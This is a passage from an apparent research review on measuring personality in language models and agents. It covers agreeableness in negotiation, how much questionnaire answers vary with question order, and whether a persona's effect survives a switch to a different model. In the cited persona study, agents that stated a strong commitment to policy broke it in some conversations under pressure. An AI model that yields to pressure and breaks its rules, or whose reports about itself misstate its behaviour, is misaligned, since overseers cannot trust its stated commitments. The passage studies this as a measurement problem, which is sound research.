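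The size of the concessions is more informative. By the end of the refund dispute, agreeable buyers had given up over 40% of their original demand, compared with less than 10% for disagreeable ones. In the artwork task, the two agents started with opposite rankings of the five works, and a complete switch to the partner's ranking would score 12 points. Agreeable agents moved by about 6 or 7 points and disagreeable ones by less than 3. Agreeableness therefore increased concessions in both settings, as one would expect.

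The agents' choice of words varied far less between settings. Highly agreeable agents used positive emotion words at a rate of about 10.3, compared with 4.6 for disagreeable ones, and these rates were almost identical in all four settings. A researcher who measured only tone would conclude that the trait has the same effect in every setting.

The paper interprets the differences between settings as sensitivity to context, because people also express a trait more in some situations than in others. That may be right, but random variation would look similar in such a small experiment. Researchers could tell the two apart by predicting which settings should bring a trait out, then repeating the test with new wordings. If the model is adapting to the setting, the settings should rank in the same order again.

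#### To other wordings and orders

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested how much self-reports depend on details that shouldn't matter. Their test, PERSIST, gave 25 open models the BFI-44 and a 27-item questionnaire on darker traits such as narcissism, with the questions in 250 orders. The main runs used a temperature of zero to limit other variation. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a 5-point scale.

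None of three changes that might have made the answers more consistent did so across all models. Letting models reason first made their answers more variable. Rewriting the questions to suit language models made no difference. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made the four largest models more consistent but the smaller ones much less consistent. Larger models were more consistent overall, but they also gave more extreme answers, and Tosato and colleagues note that a ceiling effect could produce the same consistency.

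The figure of 0.3 applies to single questions. If the answers to nine questions about a trait varied independently, their average would vary by only 0.1. The nine-level adjective prompts moved most models' scores by far more than that, so the order of the questions can't explain their effect. But question order could easily hide a difference between two neighbouring levels, or between two models without a trait prompt.

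Answers also varied more when a model played someone with schizophrenia and less when it played a Buddhist monk. The spread may therefore differ between levels in a graded battery, and an analysis that assumes equal spread could overstate the precision of the results at some levels.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but they acknowledge that they measured only self-reports. A model could answer questionnaires erratically and still behave consistently. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which simulates social networks of agents with different personalities, cites the instability of self-reports as a reason that traits which pass a questionnaire check might not last through a long interaction. The study used such a check itself and does not claim that passing it shows the traits will last.

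#### To other models

Companies often replace the model behind an agent and keep its persona, memories and rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent still behaves the same way after the change. They wrote a persona for a rule-following office assistant, with three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners, and ran it on GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

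In each conversation, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a workplace scenario with several options, and then challenged its choice. A separate model rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and checked the final choice against a list of acceptable ones. The researchers ran 5,760 conversations, including some without the persona.

| Model | Average stated commitment, of 5 | Kept to the policy | Broke it after a strong commitment | Effect of the persona on keeping to the policy |
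|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 4.90 | 93.8% | 6.2% | −0.2 points |
| DeepSeek | 4.94 | 94.5% | 5.5% | +1.2 points |
| Gemma | 4.98 | 97.1% | 2.9% | +5.8 points |

Gemma was the only model that the persona clearly helped. Someone who tested the persona on Gemma and then switched to GLM would have lost the effect, even with the same text. The differences between models were small, at most 3.3 points, and the runs covered only 12 basic scenarios, so the ranking might change with other scenarios. Still, the persona had an effect of nearly 6 points on one model and none on another, which is a good reason to repeat a test whenever the model changes.

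### When self-reports reach the ceiling

Every agent in that experiment expressed a strong commitment, rated 4 or 5 in every conversation. As with the identical self-ratings in the Canberra example, a measure that is always at its maximum can't predict which conversations will end in a broken rule. If every rating is 5, the correlation between the ratings and behaviour is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings, which is zero.

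Kang and colleagues recognise that this affects their say-do gap, the share of conversations in which an agent expressed a strong commitment and then broke the policy. Since every agent expressed one, the gap equals the share of conversations in which the agent broke the policy. It would have been much the same if the researchers had replaced the commitment with a yes to an unrelated question that every agent answered yes to.

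Self-reports at the ceiling can still be accurate. An agent that says it will follow the rules and does so 97% of the time has described itself fairly well. The three models' average self-ratings are even in the same order as their behaviour, although this would happen by chance one time in six and the averages differ by less than 0.1. The self-reports may contain some information that a 5-point scale is too coarse to show.

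A harder question would leave more room for the answers to vary. For example, the researcher could describe a specific conflict and ask the agent for the probability that it would break the rule. Kang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, asking what the policy requires in a particular scenario. Asking in the same conversation as the task may also have primed the agents to follow the rule, so they might have broken it more often if nobody had asked.

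In a graded battery, self-ratings usually fall below the ceiling at the lower levels but may still reach it at the upper ones. If self-ratings average 5.0, the top of the scale, at both levels 4 and 5, but the model gives way more often at level 5, the questionnaire can't record any further increase. The researcher should then compare the slopes for self-ratings and behaviour only over the levels where self-ratings could still rise, and report the further change in behaviour separately.
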